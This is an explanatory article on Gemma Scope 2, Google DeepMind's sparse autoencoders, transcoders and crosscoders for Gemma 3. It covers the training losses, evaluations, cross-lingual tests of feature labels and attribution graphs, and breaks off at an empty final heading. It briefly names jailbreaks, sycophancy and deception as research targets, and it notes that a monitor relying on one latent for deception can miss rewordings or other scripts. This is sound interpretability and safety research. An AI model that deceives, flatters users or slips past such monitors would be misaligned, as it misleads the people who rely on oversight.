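# Gemma Scope 2: Google DeepMind's interpretability tools for Gemma 3

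## What was released, and for which models and layers

Gemma Scope 2 is a free collection of trained tools for studying what happens inside Gemma 3, a family of Google language models whose weights anyone can download. Google DeepMind's Language Model Interpretability Team released it on 19 December 2025 to succeed a smaller collection for Gemma 2. Most of the tools are sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that break a model's internal activity into simpler parts. The others help trace how one part leads to another. In Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the team says it hopes safety researchers will use the tools to work on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training), hallucinations and sycophancy.

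The tools are for Gemma 3 only. InfoQ's *Google Releases Gemma Scope 2 to Deepen Understanding of LLM Behavior* incorrectly reported that they were for Gemini 3, Google's commercial model. The tools also don't cover Gemma 4, the newer open family described in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026).

### Why activations are hard to read, and what a sparse autoencoder does

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and passes every token through a stack of layers. At any point in the stack, the model has a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. According to *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), the list has 1,152 numbers in Gemma 3 1B (about a billion parameters) and 5,376 in the 27B version. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which transforms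 each token's activation separately. Both add their output to the residual stream, a running activation that passes from layer to layer.

An activation can't be understood by reading its numbers one at a time. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) explains that a neuron, a single unit of the network, is active for many unrelated things, and that an activation is a blend of many features (the concepts the model represents) with no marked boundaries between them. Researchers in the early days of the field had hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept.

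The blend can be separated, at least in principle, because any one activation should contain only a few features, even if the model can detect millions. The same post gives the example of a model that uses the concept of relativity when it answers a question about Einstein and the concept of eggs when it writes about omelettes, where relativity is of little use. If each feature is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across the whole list of numbers, then an activation is roughly a sum of a few directions from a very large set, and an SAE is trained to learn that set.

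It works in two steps. An encoder reads the activation $x$, a list of $n$ numbers, and produces a much longer list $f$ of $M$ strengths, nearly all of them zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x}(f) = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

In the first equation, the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the offsets $b_{\text{enc}}$ give each of the $M$ entries a score, and the function $\sigma$ sets every score to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. In the second, the decoder multiplies each direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) by its strength, sums the results and adds a constant offset $b_{\text{dec}}$. Training pushes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ towards the original $x$ while penalising the SAE for using many entries at once.

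In *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper on the release, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) call an entry in this learned dictionary a "latent" and use "feature" for the concept it may represent. The distinction matters because SAEs are trained without a list of concepts to find. After training, a latent has a number but no name, and people infer its meaning from the passages where it is active. One latent in the 2024 collection was active on "hot" in "hot cakes" and on "nail" in "hit the nail on the head", so the team took it to represent idioms, which is a reasonable guess from the examples.

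Each SAE in the suite has a width $M$, the number of latents in its dictionary, and an L0, the average number of latents active on one token. For example, an SAE with 262,144 latents and an L0 of 50, applied to the residual stream of Gemma 3 27B, replaces 5,376 individually meaningless numbers with about 50 latent strengths, drawn from a dictionary about 49 times longer than the original list. A higher L0 makes the reconstruction more accurate but leaves more latents to interpret on every token. A greater width also improves accuracy at a given L0, but not all of the added latents represent new concepts. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the first collection, notes that a latent in a narrow dictionary often splits into several specialised ones in a wider dictionary. The team released SAEs with many combinations of width and L0 because no single setting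 suits every purpose.

### The inventory

Gemma Scope 2 includes tools for all ten Gemma 3 models. The models come in five sizes (270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B), each with a pretrained (PT) version and an instruction-tuned (IT) version, which Google trained further for chat.

Besides SAEs, the suite includes three related kinds of tool. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input. Some of the suite's transcoders also have a skip connection, which adds a linear path from input to output. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on several layers at once. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) extends the transcoder to all of the model's layers. The widths below are rounded powers of two, so 64k, 256k and 512k in the technical paper are the same widths as 65k, 262k and 524k on other pages and in file names.

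| Tool | Models | Layers | Widths | Target L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs on attention output, MLP output and residual stream | all ten | every layer | 16k, 262k | 10, 100 |
| The same, wider range of settings | all ten | four | 16k, 65k, 262k; residual stream also 1m | 10, 50, 150 |
| Transcoders, with and without skip connection | all ten | every layer | 16k, 262k | 10, 100 |
| The same, wider range of settings | all ten | four | 16k, 65k, 262k | 10, 50, 150 |
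| Crosscoders on the residual stream | all ten | the same four, jointly | 65k, 262k, 524k, 1m | 50, 150 |
| CLTs, with and without skip connection | 270M and 1B only | every layer, jointly | 262k, 524k | 50, 150 |

The four layers are at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of each model's depth. In the 27B models, they are layers 16, 31, 40 and 53, counting from zero.

McDougall and colleagues give no total, but one can be calculated from their table of settings. Gemma 3 270M has 18 layers, according to *llama : add 18-layer model type for Gemma 3-270m*, a code change to llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models. The 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B models have 26, 34, 48 and 62 layers, so the five sizes have 188 in total. Each layer of each version has 12 SAEs (three sites, two widths, two L0 values) and 8 transcoders (two widths, two L0 values, with or without the skip connection). Twenty tools for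 each of 188 layers in two versions makes 7,520, of which 4,512 are SAEs.

The wider range of settings at four layers of each model adds 48 tools per layer, or 1,920 across the ten models, though some of these settings also appear in the every-layer grid. The suite also includes 80 crosscoders, 32 CLTs and some repeat runs from different random starting points. In total, it contains roughly 9,000 tools.

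These totals come from multiplying out a published table, not from counting files. The layout of the weights is consistent with the table, though this is only a partial check. The weights are hosted on Hugging Face, where Google's model card, *Gemma Scope 2*, describes one set of folders for the four chosen layers and another, with names ending in "_all", for every layer. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, has a page for a 262k transcoder at layer 41 of 27B IT. That file comes from the every-layer set, as expected, since layer 41 is not one of the four.

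Google DeepMind reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than 1 trillion trained parameters. The parameter count looks low. An SAE with 262,144 latents on the 27B residual stream needs two matrices of 5,376 by 262,144, or about 2.8 billion parameters. Going by the table, the two 27B models have 496 SAEs of that size on their residual streams and MLP outputs, and those alone would hold about 1.4 trillion parameters. Either the true total is well above 1 trillion, or the team counted fewer tools than the table lists.

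### Compared with the first Gemma Scope

The 2024 collection was already unusual for covering whole models, since most earlier work on sizeable models had looked at a single layer. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at the same three sites on every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For the largest model, Gemma 2 27B, they covered only the residual stream in three of the 46 layers, at one width. They also trained one set of transcoders, on the 2B model. Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of the 27B models, as it does for the small ones. This may be the most useful change for safety research, because some of the behaviour researchers want to explain appears only in larger models.

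The other large gap in the first collection was chat models. It had SAEs for only one, Gemma 2 9B IT, at three layers of the residual stream. Those SAEs were trained on pretraining documents wrapped in chat formatting, whereas the new ones were trained on responses that the Gemma 3 chat models wrote. Lieberum and colleagues had some reason to train so few. When they replaced the 9B chat model's activations with SAE reconstructions, SAEs trained on the base model damaged next-token predictions only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat model did. The base-model SAEs did less well on a direct measure of reconstruction error, and the researchers guessed that these SAEs missed some chat-specific features that have little effect on the next token. Those features might matter to someone studying refusals or jailbreaks, who can now use SAEs trained on the chat version of every Gemma 3 size.

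The original Gemma Scope has more sparsity levels and more closely spaced widths than Gemma Scope 2. Its main release had more than 400 SAEs, or more than 2,000 counting every sparsity level. That is about five levels per SAE on average, compared with two in Gemma Scope 2's every-layer grid. For one middle layer each of the 2B and 9B models, it also had six widths from 16k to 524k, each double the last. In Gemma Scope 2's single-layer SAEs, each width is four times the last. Researchers who want to watch latents split as the dictionary grows may still prefer Gemma 2, and Google keeps the original suite available.

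The first collection used more than 20% as much compute as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and about 15% as much as training Gemma 2 9B. It also took up about 20 pebibytes of disk space, which held saved activations. Activations for 8 billion tokens, at one site in one layer of the 9B model, take about 100 tebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues saved them because, by their calculation, storing activations for 10 to 100 days was at least ten times cheaper than running the model again to regenerate them once. Gemma Scope 2 used 110 petabytes, about five times as much storage. Few academic groups could pay for either collection, which is the main argument for a company with the hardware to do the training once and give away the results.

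### Getting the tools and choosing among them

The weights are on Hugging Face in ten repositories, one per model, under names such as "gemma-scope-2-27b-it". A landing page, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, links to all of them and to a tutorial notebook. The CC-BY-4.0 licence allows anyone to use, change and redistribute the tools, including commercially, as long as they give credit. The open-source Python library SAELens can load the weights.

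The model card for 4B IT contains errors. It describes a folder of CLTs, which exist only for 270M and 1B, and in one place it says the 4B files are for 270M PT. Its sample code tries to load layer 12 from the four-layer folder, but the four layers for the 4B models are 9, 17, 22 and 29. Layer 12 should be in the "_all" folder.

Neuronpedia's demo, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), lets visitors explore safety-relevant features in Gemma 3 27B IT without writing code. The site directs complete beginners to the demo for the first Gemma Scope. Features outside the selected examples are harder to explore. The Neuronpedia page for latent 62613 of that layer-41 transcoder, for example, draws on 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each but doesn't explain what the latent responds to.

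The team recommends residual-stream SAEs from the four-layer folders for finding features connected with some behaviour, or for steering (changing what a model does by turning a latent up or down). A width of 65k or 262k and a "medium" L0, meaning 30 to 60 active latents per token, should suit most people. The exact L0 is in a configuration file beside each set of weights.

For circuit analysis, which follows a computation from layer to layer, the team recommends the every-layer transcoders with skip connections. Wider transcoders capture more detail, but the compute needed for tracing grows quickly with width, especially for the bigger models, so the team suggests users may want to drop from a width of 262k to 16k.

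## How the sparse autoencoders are trained and how well they work

Google DeepMind trained the SAEs on activations from Gemma 3 models processing text from the same distribution as their pretraining data. Each training step used a batch of 4,096 activations. Activations from different layers can differ in size by several orders of magnitude, so McDougall and colleagues first divided each set by a constant to make its average squared length 1. This let them use the same learning rate for every SAE. After training, they rescaled the weights to undo the division, so users can feed in raw activations.

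### Deciding which latents are active

JumpReLU is the function $\sigma$ that turns the encoder's scores into strengths. Each latent $i$ has its own threshold $\theta_i$, which training adjusts along with the other weights:

$$\text{JumpReLU}(z_i) = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose three latents have scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 2.0, and thresholds of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Their strengths are then 0.8, 0 and 2.0. The first two have the same score, but only the first exceeds its threshold.

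*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) proposed using JumpReLU in SAEs instead of ReLU, which sets only negative scores to zero. When a feature is absent, its latent's score is usually low but not always negative, so ReLU lets through many weak false alarms. Subtracting 0.5 from every score before applying ReLU would remove most of them, but it would also shrink a correct detection of 2.0 to 1.5. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 sets the same false alarms to zero and leaves the 2.0 unchanged. In tests on Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the highest scores on each token.

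### Holding L0 near a target

The basic loss adds a charge for every active latent to the squared reconstruction error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}(f(x))\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_0$$

Here $\|f(x)\|_0$ is the number of active latents and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each one. Many earlier SAEs were trained with a penalty on the sum of the strengths instead, which made the strengths too small. Counting latents avoids that problem but makes the thresholds hard to train. A tiny change in a threshold usually leaves the count unchanged, so the loss has no slope for the training algorithm to follow. Rajamanoharan and colleagues addressed this with a straight-through estimator, which supplies an artificial slope whenever a score falls very close to its threshold. Averaged over a batch, these slopes estimate how the expected loss would change if the threshold moved.

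With this loss, the trainer has to find by trial and error which $\lambda$ gives the desired L0. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues replaced the linear charge with a quadratic one around a chosen target $L_0^\star$:

$$\lambda \, \frac{2}{L_0^\star}\left(\|f(x)\|_0 - L_0^\star\right)^2$$

This penalty pushes the count $L_0$ toward the target $L_0^\star$ from above or below. Its gradient with respect to $L_0$ is $4\lambda (L_0 - L_0^\star)/L_0^\star$, whereas the linear penalty has a constant gradient of $\lambda$.

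With the printed factor of $2/L_0^\star$, the two gradients match when the number of active latents is 1.25 times the target, where both equal $\lambda$. McDougall and colleagues write that the gradients roughly match at about twice the target, but there the quadratic gradient is $4\lambda$. A factor of $1/(2L_0^\star)$ would give the match they describe, so the 2 may belong in the denominator. The discrepancy doesn't affect the released weights, but anyone who copied the formula would get a penalty four times as strong as the text implies.

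The trained SAEs don't exactly match their targets for the number of active latents per token. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ran some of the Gemma 3 1B SAEs on their own text. They counted 20 to 24 active latents per token at the "small" setting and 57 to 62 at "medium", while the two lowest targets in the technical paper are 10 and 50. Some of the gap may come from the difference in text.

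### Penalising latents that are active too often

Controlling L0 doesn't stop a few latents from being active on almost every token. L0 is the sum of the latents' firing rates, and a latent's firing rate is the share of tokens on which it is active. In a dictionary of 100 latents with an L0 of 5, every latent could be active on 5% of tokens, or four could be active on 95% and the other 96 on 1.25%. The linear penalty is the same in both cases because L0 is the same.

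In practice, some latents are active much more often than others. In 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs, an older design, and that these latents tended to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of 131k latents, or fewer than about 79. But 79 latents that are each active on 10% of tokens would add almost 8 to the L0, a large share of the total in a sparse SAE.

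In a March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the same Google DeepMind team tested a remedy that adds a term to the penalty, which grows with the square of each latent's firing rate. In the example above, the sum of the squared rates is more than 14 times as large for the uneven dictionary as for the even one, so the new term strongly favours the even one. It adds almost nothing to the penalty for latents that rarely fire.

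The team trained SAEs with 131k latents from scratch on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT and compared them with standard JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs. The new term largely eliminated the very frequent latents and barely changed the distribution of the rest. Reconstruction at a given L0 was slightly worse than with standard JumpReLU but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs. Interpretability scores showed no pattern when averaged equally over latents. When the team gave frequent latents more weight, the new SAEs tended to score better than standard JumpReLU, but Gated SAEs seemed best at low L0.

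Smith and colleagues were not sure that the penalty had improved anything. It might only split each bad latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret, "effectively sweeping the problem under the rug". They also wondered whether frequent latents should be removed at all, since some might represent something real that nobody yet understood.

The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* provides some evidence for this second worry. It reports that most of these latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions and are never active together. SAEs trained from different random starting points learn different frequent latents, but those latents span the same subspace of the activations. This suggests that the subspace is a property of the model and not just an accident of SAE training. If so, a penalty that breaks up the latents may make real structure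 harder to see.

For Gemma Scope 2, the team kept the quadratic L0 penalty as the main one and added a second penalty aimed at high-frequency latents.

### Feature absorption and the Matryoshka loss

Pressure to use few latents can also distort what each latent represents. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) describes feature absorption, in which a latent for a general feature fails to activate in some cases that more specialised latents cover. In one of the paper's examples, a latent is active on female names such as "Mary", "Jane" and "Lily". A wider dictionary has room for a separate "Lily" latent, so representing "Lily" would now take two active latents, one for the name and one for the category. The SAE can use only one by building the "female name" direction into the "Lily" latent and switching the general latent off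 for that name. The general latent then means "female names except Lily", and a researcher who relies on it will miss every Lily without any warning.

The Matryoshka loss, which takes its name from Russian nesting dolls, removes much of the incentive to do this. It makes several nested parts of the dictionary reconstruct the activation on their own:

$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2$$

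Each $\hat{x}_m$ is a reconstruction that uses only the first $m$ latents, and $\mathcal{M}$ is a list of sizes. Bussmann and colleagues used five sizes, from 2,048 up to the full 65,536. If the "Lily" latent comes late in the dictionary, the reconstruction from the first 2,048 latents can't use it. A general latent that didn't activate on "Lily" would then cause an error whenever the name appeared, so training favors a general latent that does activate on it.

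Bussmann and colleagues measured absorption on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B by checking whether latents for the first letter of a word failed on particular words. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 with the Matryoshka loss and 0.49 for otherwise similar SAEs without it. The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70% against 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

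McDougall and colleagues used Matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2 but did not repeat the absorption test. They did find that early latents are active more often than late ones, as expected if the early ones are more general. They also list as an open problem whether Matryoshka SAEs resolve the splitting of broad latents into narrow ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nothing in the Matryoshka loss guarantees that the same useful features will reappear in another training run or at another sparsity level.

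### Chat versions and end-to-end finetuning

McDougall and colleagues made each SAE for the chat models by taking the finished SAE for the matching pretrained model and training it further on the chat model's own replies to user prompts from two public datasets, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

Smith and colleagues had already compared this further training with training on chats from scratch. Latents from the two methods were about equally good for detecting harmful requests, and further training was easier. The team had suspected that an old dictionary might have no latents free for new chat features, so they tried resetting a share of them before the chat training, but this made no significant difference to detection. Starting from the pretrained version also lets researchers compare a latent before and after chat training, which could help them study what chat training changes in a model.

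McDougall and colleagues also gave a select few SAEs and transcoders a short extra phase of end-to-end finetuning. Ordinary training treats all reconstruction errors of the same size alike, even though some matter much more to the model's output than others. In the extra phase, the team inserts the reconstruction into the running model and compares its next-token probabilities with the original ones:

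$$\frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\text{KL}}{1+\beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL} + 10^{-8}}$$

MSE is the reconstruction error, and KL measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. The factor $\alpha$ rescales the KL term to the size of the reconstruction error, so $\beta$ sets their relative weight. At $\beta = 1$ they count equally, and at $\beta = 0$ only the reconstruction error counts.

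### Reconstruction, firing rates and interpretability scores

McDougall and colleagues caution that there is no agreed way to measure the quality of an SAE or its latents, so they report several imperfect measures.

Two of these measure accuracy. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the reconstruction error divided by the error of always guessing the average activation, so 0 is perfect. The added prediction loss is how much worse the model gets at predicting the next token when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. The team computed both on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, about 2.1 million tokens, leaving out special tokens such as the one that marks the start of a text.

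FVU was roughly similar at all three sites, but the added loss was consistently higher for residual-stream SAEs than for those on attention or MLP outputs. A likely reason is that the residual stream carries everything the model has computed so far, whereas an error in one MLP's output damages only that layer's contribution.

The team measured firing rates on 50,000 sequences of the same length. With an aggressive frequency penalty, no latents were active on more than 10% of tokens. This confirms that the penalty prevents high-frequency latents, but it doesn't settle the team's earlier doubt, because a latent that split into several, each active on 5% of tokens, would also disappear from the count.

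To score interpretability, the team had a language model write an explanation of a latent from passages where the latent was active and passages where it wasn't. The model then used the explanation to pick out the passages that activated the latent from a shuffled set. On Gemma 3 1B PT, frequent latents scored slightly lower than rare ones. Raising L0 or width improved accuracy and lowered these scores only a little, which supports the team's advice to choose a medium L0.

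Outside researchers have since found that FVU can make the SAEs look more accurate than they are. A few activations in a language model contain very large values, which can make a single direction account for much of the variance. An SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, which improves its overall score even if it does much worse on everything else. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction and measured the error again, the median error in the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs they tested was about 2.1 times the ordinary FVU.

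The correction also changes how the layers compare. For the 16k, medium-L0 SAEs on Gemma 3 1B, ordinary FVU is 6% at layer 7, 12% at layer 13 and 20% at layer 22. Without the dominant direction, it is 13%, 27% and 27%, so layers 13 and 22 do equally poorly. The team's own figures may be less distorted, because the team left out the start-of-text token, where these huge values often occur.

A sparse autoencoder may reconstruct an activation accurately and still not divide it up as a person would. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) examined the whole set of latents active on a word, mainly in Gemma 3 270M. It grouped words by how many active latents they had in common and compared the groups with human categories such as birds. The latents matched the human categories no better than the raw activations did. They also didn't reflect which members of a category people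 consider typical, such as a robin being a more typical bird than a penguin.

Bolik and colleagues then added adjectives to nouns in 200 short sequences and found that some of the nouns' latents switched off. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents for "shovel" should have stayed active and some for "yellow" should have been added. The SAE may not be the only cause, because the model's activation for a noun already depends on the words before it. Still, a researcher can't read the active latents as a simple list of the properties the text describes.

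### Whether automatic labels hold in other wordings and languages

Most people encounter these latents through short labels on Neuronpedia. A language model writes each label from the passages that activate the latent most strongly. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested whether latents stay active on the content their labels describe when the wording, language or script changes.

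The study used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is useful because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert one to the other without losing anything, so any difference between the two versions must come from the script. Each sentence also had a paraphrase, which native speakers checked, and an unrelated sentence for comparison. There were 3,600 texts in all.

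Karne ran the sentences through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which latents were active on the last token, using 16k SAEs with an L0 of 10 to 20. The overlap (shared latents divided by all latents active on either text) averaged 0.39 across layers for an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. The English and Russian texts share no words or letters, so at least some latents seem to respond to meaning.

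To test the labels, Karne selected latents that were active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase and whose labels described content. If such a label is right, the latent should also be active on other versions of the sentence. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the latent was inactive.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
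|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the latents missed the Serbian versions about four times as often as the English paraphrases, averaged over the Latin and Cyrillic scripts. The script made almost no difference at layer 16, but by layer 53 the miss rate was 1.35 times as high in Cyrillic as in Latin. A layer 40 latent labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. Labels from two language models gave nearly the same results, so the choice of labeller doesn't explain the misses.

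Karne suggests that latents work best on the kinds of text that are most common in the model's training data. English is far more common on the web than Serbian, and online Serbian is more often written in Latin script than in Cyrillic. Karne didn't test this explanation directly.

The gap between English and Serbian is probably somewhat exaggerated, because Karne chose latents that already worked in English and Russian. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem. Karne notes that a more general latent may sometimes activate instead of the missing one, in which case the SAE still captures some of the meaning. But someone monitoring a single latent for a concept such as deception would still miss those cases. Even simple rewording in English caused a miss 7% to 15% of the time.

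## Transcoders and multi-layer tools for tracing computations

An SAE describes an activation at one point in the model, but not the computation that produced it. Suppose one latent is active on "Copenhagen" before an MLP, and another, for Denmark, is active after it. The first may have activated the second, but its effect would have passed through thousands of nonlinear neurons. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) introduced a tool for tracing a computation through the MLP.

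### Transcoders and skip connections

A transcoder has the same kind of encoder $f$ and decoder $\hat{y}$ as an SAE, but its target is the MLP's output $y_{\text{MLP}}(x)$ instead of the input $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}} = \|y_{\text{MLP}}(x) - \hat{y}(f(x))\|_2^2$$

As with SAEs, a sparsity penalty keeps the number of active latents low. The latents replace the MLP's neurons. Each one detects a direction in the input and, when active, adds a direction to the output.

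This makes the links between latents simple, because the residual stream is a running sum. An active latent $s$ adds its strength $a_s$ times its decoder direction $d_s$ to the stream. A later latent $t$ is scored by the dot product of the stream with its encoder direction $e_t$, so the direct contribution of $s$ on the same token is $a_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$. If $a_s$ is 3 and the dot product $d_s \cdot e_t$ is 0.5, the contribution is 1.5. If everything else adds 1.0, the score is 2.5, which exceeds a threshold of 2, whereas without $s$ it would be 1.0 and $t$ would be inactive.

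Attention complicates this because the weights it uses to mix information from different tokens depend on the activations. Normalisation also complicates it because it divides each activation by a measure of its size. For a single prompt, however, a researcher can record the attention weights and the divisors and hold them fixed. Both steps then only multiply by constants, and contributions from other tokens add up in the same way. The drawback is that the analysis shows what information attention moved, but not why.

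A skip connection adds a linear path from the transcoder's input to its output:

$$\hat{y}_{\text{skip}}(f, x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\,x$$

McDougall and colleagues give two reasons for the skip connection. First, MLPs seem to behave partly linearly, and a transcoder without a skip connection has to use latents to represent the linear part. Second, a model may spread one feature over several layers, some of which just pass it along or rotate it. The skip connection can carry such a feature through, leaving the latents to represent what is new or nonlinear. For a 16k transcoder on Gemma 3 1B, it adds only about 3.5% to the parameters.

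In the team's tests, skip connections lowered the reconstruction error at a given L0. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose had already found in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) that skip transcoders offered a better trade-off between interpretability scores and damage to the model's predictions than SAEs did.

### Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders

Tools trained on one layer at a time often find the same feature in several layers. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton et al., 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which two features persist through several layers and combine into a third. Separate SAEs for each layer would need 13 latents to represent these three features, whereas an ideal crosscoder would need three.

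Each crosscoder in Gemma Scope 2 learns from the residual stream at four layers together. It is "weakly causal", meaning each latent reads one layer and helps reconstruct only that layer and later ones, so the crosscoder can't use later layers to explain earlier activations. In the 27B models, a latent that reads layer 31 can help reconstruct layers 31, 40 and 53, but not 16.

Lindsey and colleagues found that, because of this rule, weakly causal crosscoders on an 18-layer model needed three to four times as many latents as unrestricted ones to do equally well. But unrestricted latents may not combine information from as many layers as their design allows. *fmxcoders*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reports that, on average, only one or two layers effectively drive each latent in a standard crosscoder.

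A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) applies a similar rule to MLPs. Its latents at layer $\ell'$ read that layer's MLP input and help predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ is the list of latent strengths at layer $\ell'$, and each pair of layers has its own decoder block $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$. In the versions with skip connections, each skip connection stays within one layer.

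The number of decoder blocks in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) grows with the square of the number of layers. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, so separate transcoders need 26 decoder blocks. In a CLT, the first layer's latents write to 26 layers, the next layer's to 25, and so on, for a total of 351 blocks. Larger models also have longer activation vectors, so each block is bigger. With the same number of latents per layer, a CLT for the 4B model would need about 3.8 times as many decoder parameters as one for 1B, and a CLT for 27B about 26 times as many. This is probably why the released CLTs stop at 1B. A four-layer crosscoder needs only ten blocks, which made it practical to train one even for the largest models.

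### Starting from single-layer tools

McDougall and colleagues built the multi-layer tools from already trained single-layer ones to save training time. Matryoshka training puts the more general latents early in each dictionary, so the team took latents from the start of each. Simply joining them produced many near-duplicates, because different layers had latents for much the same concept.

The team therefore worked through the layers in order. After choosing a latent, they excluded the most similar latents in later layers, measuring similarity by the dot product of the earlier latent's decoder direction and the later latent's encoder direction. The combined tool began with far more active latents than the team wanted, so they set a high L0 target and lowered it over 50,000 steps.

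The decoder directions in the crosscoder the team tracked stayed fairly close to their starting values. McDougall and colleagues take this as a sign that single-layer latents are good approximations of what a multi-layer tool needs. It could also mean that training would have left the directions close to any starting values.

It is unclear whether the team trained these tools with JumpReLU from the start or with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the highest scores across a whole batch of tokens. Google DeepMind's announcement describes all the released models as JumpReLU models. An appendix to the technical paper describes BatchTopK as an experiment and says the release includes only JumpReLU, but it also says the team "typically" trained multi-layer tools with BatchTopK and converted them to JumpReLU afterwards. The finished files could therefore be JumpReLU models under either method.

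Gemma Scope 2's training method may affect the quality of its cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with a target of 360 active latents per token across all layers. With BatchTopK, replacing the batch selection with fixed thresholds raised the fraction of variance unexplained from 27.0% to 29.0%. JumpReLU with Gemma Scope 2's quadratic penalty did worse, at 32.2%. It also stalled above the target, at 452 active latents, and left 41% of the dictionary dead (never active). However, those CLTs started from random weights. Gemma Scope 2's CLTs started from trained latents, which may have avoided some of these problems.

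### How an attribution graph is built

An attribution graph traces how a model arrived at its next token on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes the method. In one example, an 18-layer research model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG".

The researcher first runs the model on a prompt and holds the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values from that run. The researcher then replaces the MLP outputs with the transcoders' predictions and adds back each prediction's error, so the modified model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

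The graph has a node for each prompt token, each active latent at each token, each transcoder error and each likely next token. An edge is one node's contribution to another, calculated as above. For a CLT, the edge between two latents sums what the earlier one writes at every layer before the later one reads.

Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the next step is to find the important ones. The method ignores the signs of the edges and scales them so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. If a latent supplies 40% of the input to a second latent, which supplies 50% of the input to the next token, that path has a strength of 20%. With the scaled edges in a matrix $A$, the total over paths of every length is:

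$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then keeps the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. On another acronym prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes, while a node threshold of 95% left 236.

Ameisen and colleagues then grouped similar latents by hand. In the "DAG" graph, the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to latents that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and those latents lead to others that promote "DAG".

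The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model. A transcoder's error has no incoming edges, so the graph doesn't show what caused it. The substitute may also reach the right answer in a different way from the model. Researchers can use the open-source program *circuit-tracer* to test a graph by changing a latent's strength in the model and checking whether the predicted effects follow. When Ameisen and colleagues turned off latents on 20 prompts, the effects on later latents correlated at 0.72 with the influence in the graphs. In broader tests, the substitute and the model responded similarly one layer after a change, but the differences grew over later layers.

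### Why a smaller graph may not be a better one

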